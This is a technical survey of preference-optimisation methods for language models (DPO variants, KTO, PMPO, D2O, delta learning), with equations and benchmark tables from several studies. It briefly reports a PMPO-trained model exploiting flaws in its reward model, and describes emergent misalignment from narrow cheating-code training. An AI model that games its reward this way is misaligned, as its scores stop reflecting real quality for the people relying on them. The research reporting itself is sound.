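They set β to 0.05 and λ to 2.5. Suppose two policies have the same gap of 5 between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. In the first, the chosen response's log-ratio has risen by 2 and the rejected one's has fallen by 3. In the second, the chosen response's has fallen by 1 and the rejected one's by 6. Ordinary DPO gives both policies a loss of 0.576, whereas DPO-Positive gives the first the same loss and the second a loss of 2.35. Under DPO-Positive, the rejected response's log-ratio would have to fall by 51 to make up for a fall of 1 in the chosen response's.

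Cho and colleagues write the formula with λ inside the brackets that β multiplies. In that form, λ = 2.5 would be a much weaker penalty, and a fall of 3.5 in the rejected log-ratio could offset it. Bielik's setting is equivalent to λ = 50 in this form, so a developer copying a value of λ needs to check which formula it was used in.

Human annotators wrote some of Bielik's training pairs, and Mistral, LLaMA-based models and an earlier Bielik produced others. Two language models scored the responses from 0 to 10, and the team discarded pairs whose scores were less than two points apart. The final 72,000 examples mainly taught a preferred style, such as good formatting and storytelling, and were not aimed at safety. Removing pairs with close scores may have reduced displacement, although a model can represent two responses similarly even when they differ in quality.

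Cho and colleagues object that DPO-Positive has the same theoretical flaw as DPO. Its loss still approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, even if the chosen response is unlikely. But with a penalty as strong as Bielik's, a policy would have to reduce the rejected response's probability by an extremely large factor to offset a fall in the chosen response's probability.

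A more common remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss, but the SFT weight is hard to choose. With β at 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1, the SFT term initially pushes up the chosen response's probability 20 times as strongly as DPO does, and its share grows as DPO's push weakens. The policy may then overfit to the chosen responses or drift from the reference model. In Cho and colleagues' plots of the loss, SFT weights of 0.1 or less did not fix the original problem.

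Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the policy can reduce its loss by making the rejected response less likely. The loss replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. If the mixture is half and half, its value can't fall below half the reference probability, so any further progress has to come from making the chosen response more likely. For a single pair, they prove that the best policy gives the chosen response a probability of 1, and that this probability never drops below half its starting value during training as long as every step reduces the loss.

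Developers can also filter the data. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length. This prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again.

### KTO and PMPO: learning without pairs

KTO, which Ociepa and colleagues tried before choosing DPO-Positive, learns from answers with individual labels. It compares each answer's log-ratio ℓ with a baseline z, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. Leaving out the weights that let developers balance the two kinds of example, the losses are

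good answer: 1 − σ(β · (ℓ − z))

bad answer: 1 − σ(β · (z − ℓ))

In KTO, a bad answer's loss falls as its log-ratio drops below the baseline. The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so KTO gives the most weight to answers near the baseline. It gives almost none to a bad answer that the policy already makes much less likely than the reference model does, or to one that the policy makes much more likely. DPO instead gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly. KTO's weighting limits the damage from wrong labels, but it may also leave some serious mistakes uncorrected.

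PMPO goes further and can learn from good answers alone, bad answers alone or both. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, have the policy maximise

α · average log π(good) − (1 − α) · average log π(bad) − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The setting α controls the balance. At 1 the policy learns only from good answers, and at 0 only from bad ones.

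The derivation starts from an ideal policy, which is the reference model with its bad answers removed. In the earlier example, this policy would give the good answer a probability of 0.222, the bad answer 0 and the others 0.778. A model can reach it by imitating only the acceptable answers or, equivalently, by imitating everything the reference model writes and subtracting the bad answers. The KL term is the imitation part of the second method, so it follows from the derivation and is not an optional safeguard.

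The same example shows why learning from bad answers alone needs a strong KL term to keep the policy close to the reference model. With α at 0 and β at 20, the best policy gives the three groups probabilities of 0.211, 0.053 and 0.737, which roughly halves the bad answer's probability. At β = 10, that probability falls to zero. Below 10, the penalty on the bad answer outweighs the KL term, and the objective can grow without limit as the bad answer's log-probability falls. The threshold is 1 divided by the share of the reference model's answers that are bad, which is 0.1 in this example.

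The direction of the divergence matters too. RLHF's KL penalty averages over the policy's answers, so an answer that the policy has dropped no longer contributes to it. In the example, dropping the bad answer entirely would incur a penalty of only 0.105, and no value of β could stop that answer's log-probability from falling. PMPO averages over the reference model's answers, so its penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability for any of them approaches zero.

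In most of Abdolmaleki and colleagues' experiments, half of the samples counted as bad, which gives a threshold of 2. They used this value when learning from bad answers alone. On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, learning from bad examples alone needed a β above 1 to work well. Learning from good examples alone worked at every β they tried, including zero.

The paper's clearest result comes from a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks. The dataset had 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them poor, with the actions in 40,000 of these labelled as good or bad. Imitating every recorded attempt served as the tie to the reference policy.

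| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate all attempts | 24 |
| Good actions only | 27 |
| Imitate all attempts, plus good actions | 26 |
| Imitate all attempts, minus bad actions | 77 |
| Imitate all attempts, plus good and minus bad actions | 93 |

The good actions alone were too few to learn from, and the bad actions showed which parts of the full dataset to avoid. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong.

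With language models, the advantage was smaller. The experiment trained Gemma 2B on 500,000 prompts, and the model generated four answers to each. A reward model labelled the top two as good and the bottom two as bad. All three versions of PMPO improved the reward, and the combined version learned fastest. It was competitive with DPO, which used only the best and worst answers. But the combined version was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model, and midway through training its results in GPT-4's comparisons began to worsen.

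On the control tasks, DPO did well when the policy chose among a fixed set of actions. When actions could take any value in a range, DPO needed a beta of 20 and learned slowly. PMPO's main advantage over DPO is therefore that it can learn from data DPO cannot use, such as a prompt with three bad answers and no good one.

### D2O: human-labelled bad answers against the model's own

People may find it easier to identify a harmful answer than to write or recognise an ideal one. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) observed that even the preferred responses in safety datasets can be harmful, so DPO trains the policy to repeat some harmful responses. Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation (D2O), discards the preferred responses and keeps only those that people labelled as bad.

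The policy's own answers take the place of the chosen response. For each prompt, D2O compares the bad answer with the average over K answers written by the model:

loss = − log σ( (β/K) · Σᵢ ℓᵢ − α · ℓ_bad )

Each ℓ is again a log-ratio between the policy and a reference model. If one of the model's answers is harmful, the others reduce its effect. Duan and colleagues used 11 answers per prompt and set both α and β to 0.1. They trained Alpaca 7B on about 14,000 prompts from SafeRLHF and scored the results with separate reward models. They also had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the original Alpaca's.

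| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Reversed SFT loss on bad answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO-style loss on bad answers alone | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO with the model's own answers as chosen | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
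| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D2O without special instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

Replacing the dataset's chosen responses with the model's own made the DPO-trained model safer and more helpful. Averaging over the answers, as D2O does, reduced harmfulness further but made the model somewhat less helpful. Training with the reversed SFT loss barely changed the model's harmfulness, and the model kept its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Duan and colleagues describe this loss as causing "catastrophic unlearning", but in this run the training seems to have been more ineffective than destructive.

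The last row complicates the claim that D2O learns from bad examples alone. When Alpaca wrote its own answers, the researchers gave it various instructions, including moral ones. Without these instructions, almost all of the reduction in harmfulness disappeared. The instructions led Alpaca to write better answers for D2O to contrast with the bad ones, so they partly replaced good examples.

Good examples also raised helpfulness in a test with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. When Duan and colleagues added high-quality answers that GPT-4o had selected, the helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78, while the harmfulness score fell only slightly, from −15.13 to −15.35.

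### What bad examples add to good ones

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing code that cheats, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) used bad examples to counter this effect. During training on the coding task, the model reviewed its own answers and flagged unethical ones. Each flagged answer became the rejected response in a pair, and an ethical alternative became the chosen response. The total loss was the SFT loss for the coding task plus 0.1 times the DPO loss.

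A larger model scored the trained model's answers to 24 harmless questions. Over five runs, the average alignment score was 91 with this method and 85 with no countermeasure. The six-point gap is hard to interpret because the larger model sometimes gave 85 or 90 to harmless answers that it merely disagreed with. The trained model learned the coding task equally well with and without the method. Kolář reports that SFT alone, without bad examples, failed to steer the model, but gives no figures.

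Hamdan and Yuret measured the contribution of bad examples more directly. They trained one copy of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on wrong answers, using ordinary SFT for both. To answer a new question, their system subtracted each option's log-probability under the second copy from its log-probability under the first, then picked the option with the highest result. Neither copy has to lower the probability of its training examples, so this method avoids the problem of pushing a bad example's probability down without limit.

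On a set of school science questions, Mistral 7B scored 60.0% before training, 66.3% after SFT on correct answers and 81.2% when the second copy was added. Increasing the wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the correct answers added less than one. The system did about as well when the first copy had no training on correct answers. Hamdan and Yuret argue that so few wrong answers can't have taught the model much science and must instead have helped it use what it already knew.

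Plausible wrong answers helped most, but even irrelevant text from another test brought the score to about 70%. Some of the gain may therefore come from recognising how wrong options are written. The method also can't easily generate text, so these results don't show that bad examples would help a chat model as much.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments did involve generation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, and the model made eight fresh attempts at each. One version learned only from its correct attempts and another only from its wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256. The AIME problems are much harder than the MATH ones.

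| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct attempts at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

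Training a model only by penalising its wrong attempts worked nearly as well as PPO on MATH when the model had one attempt per problem. It also kept the model's answers varied. Rewarding correct attempts concentrated probability on a few solutions, so the model did worse than the untrained one when both had many attempts. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are less reliable because the test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

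The starting model already solved 63% of MATH problems in one attempt, so a correct answer was often its most likely alternative to a wrong one. This makes the result less surprising, and the result may not hold for a model that rarely finds the right answer. Zhu and colleagues describe the method as refining what a model knows, and recommend their weighted version for models with strong prior knowledge.

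*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) disputes how general the finding is. It confirms that negative examples keep answers varied, but reports that training on only correct or only wrong attempts damaged reasoning, and that the damage grew as training continued. On a Qwen mathematics model, learning from wrong attempts alone merely matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO, when the model had 32 tries. The paper concludes that negative-only training succeeds only on certain models and that both kinds of example are necessary.

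The kind of mistake also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trained a separate model to write solutions that look well reasoned but reach the wrong answer. Across three models and seven benchmarks, using these solutions as bad examples gave better results than the alternatives. Simpler ways of choosing bad examples often left the model worse than after reinforcement learning alone. The plausible solutions mostly contained subtle errors of knowledge, so a model couldn't reject them just by noticing obvious gaps in logic.

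## Does the quality of the good answer matter more than its contrast with the bad one?

Both matter, and the balance depends on how good the chosen responses are. If they are worse than the model's own answers, they limit what the model can learn from DPO. Once they are about as good, a clear gap between the chosen and rejected responses can be enough to improve the model, even when SFT on the same chosen responses makes it worse. The writer of the rejected responses also matters. In one set of experiments, changing that writer while keeping the chosen responses fixed changed a model's programming score by nearly six points.

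### The best policy for a given dataset

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, make the case for quality. They begin by working out which policy minimises the DPO loss. Suppose the chosen responses to a prompt come from one distribution, π_w, and the rejected responses come independently from another, π_l. The best policy is then

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

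The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results so they add up to 1. An answer gains probability if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. The formula holds whether or not the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences.

The table works through an example with three possible answers and a beta of 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
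| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chosen responses | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Rejected responses | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chosen divided by rejected | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |
| Reference times this ratio | 0.167 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Best policy | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Comparing A and B shows where the ratio comes from. The dataset has B chosen and A rejected in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs, and the reverse in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. B therefore beats A nine times out of ten when the two are paired, and DPO adjusts the implicit rewards until they predict those odds. These 9:1 odds equal B's ratio of 3 divided by A's ratio of 0.33. The logarithm of the ratio therefore acts as the reward, and the rest of the formula is the same as for the RLHF optimum.

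DPO needs some contrast, because if the chosen and rejected responses had the same distribution, every ratio would be 1 and the policy would not change. If the rejected responses came from the reference model and beta were 1, π_l and π_ref would cancel, and the best policy would match the distribution of the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues argue from this case that the quality of the chosen responses limits DPO, and that a model can't be expected to write much better answers than those.

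The formula doesn't impose that limit in general. In the example, B makes up 60% of the chosen responses but 71% of the best policy's answers, because the rejected responses contain less of B than the reference model does. Lowering beta increases B's share much more. At the common setting of 0.1, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power, and B's share exceeds 99.99%. If B is the best answer, the policy is then much better than its chosen examples.

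Pan and colleagues also use the formula to argue that the rejected responses often matter less. If an answer makes up 0.1% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones, its ratio of chosen to rejected is 0.01. If it makes up 20% of the rejected ones, the ratio is 0.005. Training suppresses the answer in both cases, so making the rejected responses worse may add little once they contrast enough with the chosen ones.

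### Changing one response at a time

Pan and colleagues tested these ideas on Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had been through SFT but not DPO. They gathered five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained the model on different combinations of these responses. The last column is the plain average of scores on five benchmarks, the three shown plus MMLU and the instruction-following test IFEval.

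| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 | 54.5 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 | 59.8 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 | 60.2 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 | 64.3 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 | 62.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 | 62.8 |
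| Best / high | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 | 62.0 |

The quality of the chosen response mattered more than that of the rejected one. Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval and more than four on average, while making the rejected response worse, from high to worst, added 2.9 points on AlpacaEval and 2.3 on average. The rejected response still mattered, since the widest contrast gave the best result on four of the five benchmarks. On a smaller dataset with 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant, AlpacaEval scores rose from 15.2 to 20.9 as the chosen responses improved. When only the rejected responses changed, scores stayed between 19.2 and 20.9, with no clear trend.

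Improving the chosen response while the rejected one stays the same also widens the gap between them, so this comparison can't separate quality from contrast. Pan and colleagues came closer to separating them in another experiment, where they measured both quality and the gap with the reward model's scores, where higher is better.

| What changed | Average score of chosen responses | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
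|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, with a large gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3 → 33.0 |
| Quality, with a small gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3 → 28.4 |
| Gap, with the better chosen responses | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6 → 33.0 |
| Gap, with slightly worse chosen responses | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4 → 29.2 |

The strongest evidence that quality matters more comes from AlpacaEval. Better chosen responses added 7 to 9 points there, while widening the quality gap by pairing the same chosen responses with worse rejected ones added about one. The difference is smaller on other tests. On GSM8K, for example, better chosen responses added 0.7 points when the gap was large and 2.8 when it was small. AlpacaEval may be especially sensitive to this kind of quality because it measures which answers a language model prefers, which is close to what the reward model's ranking predicts.

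The model also gained more from its own answers when the chosen responses were good. Mixing in 10% of data with its own answers then raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4, compared with a rise from 25.8 to 27.7 when the chosen responses were poor.

### When DPO turns into imitation

The contrast contributes almost nothing when the chosen responses are fixed, the current policy writes a new rejected response at every step, and beta is small. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO then does nearly the same thing as SFT on the chosen responses with a KL penalty.

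Probabilities must add up to 1, so the average of ∇ log π over a policy's own answers is zero. With a small beta, the DPO weight stays close to one half for every pair. When the rejected responses are the policy's own answers, the downward pushes on them therefore cancel out on average, which leaves the upward push on the chosen responses.

The experimental results were roughly consistent with the proof. On AlpacaEval, this form of DPO scored 37.6 with UltraFeedback and 19.0 with Open Assistant, while further SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8 and 18.7. The proof relies on the rejected responses being ordinary samples from the current policy, so it doesn't apply if a developer uses only the policy's mistakes or another model's answers as the rejected responses.

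### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues, who introduced strong-over-weak pairs from small models, argue that contrast alone can be enough. Under their delta learning hypothesis, a model can improve by learning the difference between two responses even if the chosen one is no better than the model's own answers. In that case, SFT on the chosen response wouldn't help and might make the model worse.

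They demonstrated this using the number of bold section headings in an answer as a measure of "quality", because a program can count them. Llama 3.2 3B normally averaged 5.9 headings per answer. They trained it on responses with fixed numbers of headings, then counted the headings in its answers again.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
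| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Both responses in the "3 over 2" pairs had fewer headings than the model's usual answers, but DPO raised the number of headings from 5.9 to 81.1. The control runs show that the direction of the difference between the two responses caused the increase. The model learned to use more headings, until it was turning nearly every word into one. The test also shows a danger of learning from contrast, because nothing in the pairs indicated when to stop adding headings.

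This result is hard to reconcile with another of Pan and colleagues' theorems. According to that theorem, a DPO training step doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the preference data, so DPO can't promote an excellent answer that the dataset lacks. But no response in the headings data had 81 headings, and answers with 81 headings still became common. The density-ratio formula can't predict this either, since the ratio for an answer missing from both sets is zero divided by zero.

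The theorem's proof assumes that training can adjust each answer's log-ratio without affecting the others, which isn't true of a real network. An update that favours an answer with three headings over one with two can also favour six headings over five, or 81 over 80.

The theorem can fail even without shared parameters, because an answer missing from the data can gain some of the probability that a rejected answer loses, as in Xu and colleagues' simulation.

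A weaker version of the claim is still true. DPO does not directly raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data. That answer may still become more likely, depending on how the model generalises from the pairs it was trained on, but a bad answer may become more likely in the same way.

Geng and colleagues also tested general response quality. They removed responses by stronger models from UltraFeedback, so that all the chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama 3.2 3B. SFT on these responses cut Llama 3.1 8B's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5. In another test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B. Its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3, compared with 62.7 after SFT on its own answers and 63.2 when they reversed the pairs. These gains are much smaller than the change in headings,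 but they are in the predicted direction.

### Why two poor teachers can help a better student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. They represent each model as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, where a true arrow sorts every input correctly. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the true one. The model is always right at 0°, right 80% of the time at 36°, and no better than chance at 90°.

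When a student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a worse teacher's, training moves the student's vector, on average, in the direction of the better teacher's vector minus the worse teacher's. Each teacher's vector has a part that points along the true vector and a part that represents the teacher's errors. The better teacher's vector has more of the first part, so some of it is left after the subtraction, even if both teachers are worse than the student.

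The teachers' errors also remain, but two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. The teachers' errors are therefore unlikely to reinforce the student's, and a little training does more good than harm.

For example, a student might be right 80% of the time and its two teachers 70% and 60%. The useful parts of the teachers' arrows then have lengths of 0.588 and 0.309, a difference of 0.279. Geng and colleagues calculate that in more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student.

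The improvement would be small, though. If all the errors are exactly perpendicular, the error part of the difference has a length of about 1.25, more than four times that of the useful part. Stopping training at the best moment raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only about 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, the student's arrow ends up pointing along the difference between the teachers, and its accuracy falls to about 57%. The proof explains why weak pairs can help and why stopping early matters, but not why the gains in language models are much larger.

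### The Tülu 3 recipe with weaker data

The largest test of delta learning used the preference data for Tülu 3. The original recipe collects responses from strong models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. GPT-4o scores the responses, and the highest-scoring one becomes the chosen response, while a lower-scoring one becomes the rejected response. DPO then trains Tülu 3 8B on these pairs, starting from its SFT checkpoint.

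Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the checkpoint but replaced every response. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B all the rejected ones. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. GPT-4o rated the new chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the originals. The scores in the table are averages over 11 benchmarks.

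| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu 3 8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

Training on the cheap pairs worked as well as training on the original data. Even when the chosen responses came from a model that scored 11.4 points below Tülu, training led to a gain of 2.1 points.

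The averages understate the quality of the chosen responses on some subjects. Qwen 2.5 3B scored about the same as Tülu overall, but on MATH it scored 63.1 and Tülu scored 31.2. Tülu's rise to 42.6 on that test could therefore come from learning from a model that was better at maths. Other results are stronger evidence that contrast matters. On IFEval, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0 and Tülu 71.3, but training on the Qwen pairs raised Tülu's score to 78.6. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B scored slightly below Tülu, but training on the Llama pairs raised Tülu's score from 76.0 to 81.5.

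Geng and colleagues then trained Tülu on all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the average gap between the chosen and rejected responses grew, up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. The gap in the original Tülu 3 data is already larger than that. Once the chosen responses were about as good as Tülu's own, improving them further made little difference. Preference training on responses from the 3-billion-parameter model helped more than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one, though Tülu had already had SFT on strong data, so it may have had little left to gain from imitation.

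Two of the 21 pairings made Tülu worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32-billion or 14-billion model wrote the rejected ones. During training, Tülu became less likely to produce either the chosen or the rejected responses, which is a form of likelihood displacement. Since even the rejected responses were far better than Tülu's own, Geng and colleagues suspect that training made good behaviour less likely.

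Labelling pairs by model size worked about as well as labelling them with GPT-4o. The two methods agreed on 80.5% of pairs, and the average score was 63.4 with size labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o labels. The recipe also worked on OLMo 2 7B, raising its score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own preference data.

### Why the two studies disagree

Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues started from the same Tülu checkpoint, so the starting model can't explain why their conclusions differ. A more likely explanation is that they studied different ranges of quality. UltraFeedback's original answers come from models released in 2023 or earlier, and many of the answers ranked low or medium were probably worse than Tülu's own would have been. Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters in that range. Chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is much weaker than Tülu,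 produced only a third of the gain from the 3-billion-parameter model's responses. Pan and colleagues don't report reward-model scores for Tülu's own answers, so we can't check where on their scale the benefit of better responses should level off.

The two studies also disagree partly because they use different benchmarks. Much of the effect of quality in Pan and colleagues' experiments appears on AlpacaEval, which is one of five tests in their study and one of 11 in the other. But the studies disagree somewhat even on AlpacaEval. Tülu scored 32.8 on it after training on the original Tülu 3 data, whose chosen responses are better, and 36.1 after training on the weaker Qwen responses. The datasets also differ in writers, style and the gap between chosen and rejected responses, so this comparison doesn't refute Pan and colleagues, but it shows that a dataset whose chosen responses are better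 doesn't always produce a better model.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found that the benefit of having a stronger model write the chosen responses can depend on the subject. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote all the rejected responses, and models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters wrote the chosen ones. Using stronger models barely changed Nemotron's results in mathematics, where it was already good, but steadily improved its results in science and programming. Stronger models raised both the quality of the chosen responses and the gap between them and the rejected ones, so the experiment shows only the combined benefit.

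Lee and colleagues also tested whether the contrast has to be between a right and a wrong answer. They took one model's solutions to 3,500 problems and paired them in every combination of correct and incorrect. Training Nemotron to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones gave the best result, raising its average mathematics score from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Pairs of two incorrect solutions gave the worst, 71.9%. Even training it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones helped slightly.

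Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns more from the quality of the reasoning than from the final answer. But their best and worst combinations differ by only 1.1 points, so the experiment is weak evidence about which kind of contrast matters. Reversed pairs also helped, which should not happen if the model learns correctness from the contrast, so part of the gain may come from preference training in general. In Geng and colleagues' tests, however, reversed pairs made Llama worse.

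### Delta learning in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* describes the use of delta learning in a complete training pipeline. After SFT, the developers tried further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, but this made their reasoning model worse. So they turned to DPO, pairing Qwen3 32B's responses with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B. They used a single pair of models partly because few open models showed their reasoning, so there was no large pool to draw on.

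| Benchmark | 7B after SFT | 7B after DPO | 32B after SFT | 32B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |

DPO improved mathematics, programming and general chat but made both models slightly worse at following precise instructions. Later reinforcement learning more than made up for that loss.

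The chosen responses came from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, which scored 90.2 on LiveCodeBench, well above either Olmo model after SFT. Because Olmo 3 combined good chosen responses with a very large gap between chosen and rejected, its results don't show that weak chosen responses would have worked as well. They do support the narrower point that a model can learn something from contrast that it can't learn from imitation, since the same kind of response made the model worse when used for SFT but improved it when used in DPO. The ordinary chat model also trained on judged pairs from a pool of models, and the developers report that these complemented the large-gap pairs.

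### When a single pair of models fails

Curci and colleagues had much less success with delta learning. They started with a preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which a language model had judged responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of a fixed pair of models from one family, always preferring the larger model's response. They tried several pairs, including the one used for Olmo 3, Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, but with long reasoning switched off.

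| Change in OLMo 2 1B's score | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many writers and a judge | +7.8 | +4.5 | +0.6 | +6.3 | +4.8 |
| One pair of writers (average over pairs) | −0.3 | +0.3 | −1.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

Their explanation is that the policy learned to recognise which model wrote a response rather than which response was better. During training on single pairs, the implicit rewards ranked the responses correctly about 27 percentage points more often than with the original data, yet benchmark scores didn't improve. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the chosen response was the longer one more than 80% of the time. The OLMo pairs had no such length bias, but formatting could still reveal which model wrote a response. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier given only features such as bold text and hash signs separated the chosen and rejected responses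 perfectly for one pair of models and fairly well for another.

If this explanation is right, using responses from more models should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues divided nine models into three tiers by their benchmark scores and always labelled the response from the higher tier as the better one. Compared with single pairs, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2 1.5B. It rose slightly for a third model and not at all for Mistral 7B. All four still did worse than with the original judged data, so the judge or some other difference in the responses must also have contributed.

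They didn't remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so the evidence that style caused the failure is indirect. Geng and colleagues' single pairs must also have contained stylistic clues, yet training on them worked as well as training on judged data for two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Curci and colleagues mostly trained smaller or older models, which might rely more on these clues, but neither group tested this.

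*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure. Training Qwen3 8B to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search agent's responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter version lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of questions that require several linked facts. The paper suggests that the two agents had learned from tasks of different difficulty and developed different skills, so the larger one was not simply a better version of the smaller. It also found that model size is a less reliable way to label the better response for reasoning than for search. Among pairs in which an exact match with the reference answer could identify a winner, the larger model's response won 84.5% to 89.1% of the time for search tasks but only about 66% of the time for reasoning.

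### Who should write the bad answers?

The experiments so far mostly changed the chosen response, or changed both. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the chosen responses fixed and varied only the source of the rejected ones. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write programs, first with SFT on GPT-4o's solutions to about 76,000 problems, then with DPO on 24,248 new problems. GPT-4o wrote every chosen response for DPO. Chosen responses had to pass the problem's tests, and rejected ones had to fail at least one.

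Researchers often use the student's own failures as the rejected responses, on the theory that a model should learn from its own mistakes. Cai and colleagues compared these with failures from smaller models that had not been through the SFT stage. The table shows the percentage of 5,000 new problems solved, averaged over four attempts at each. "More SFT" means further training on the same chosen responses with no bad examples.

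| Student | More SFT | DPO, failures from the student before SFT | DPO, failures from the student after SFT | DPO, failures from the best smaller Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 67.5 |

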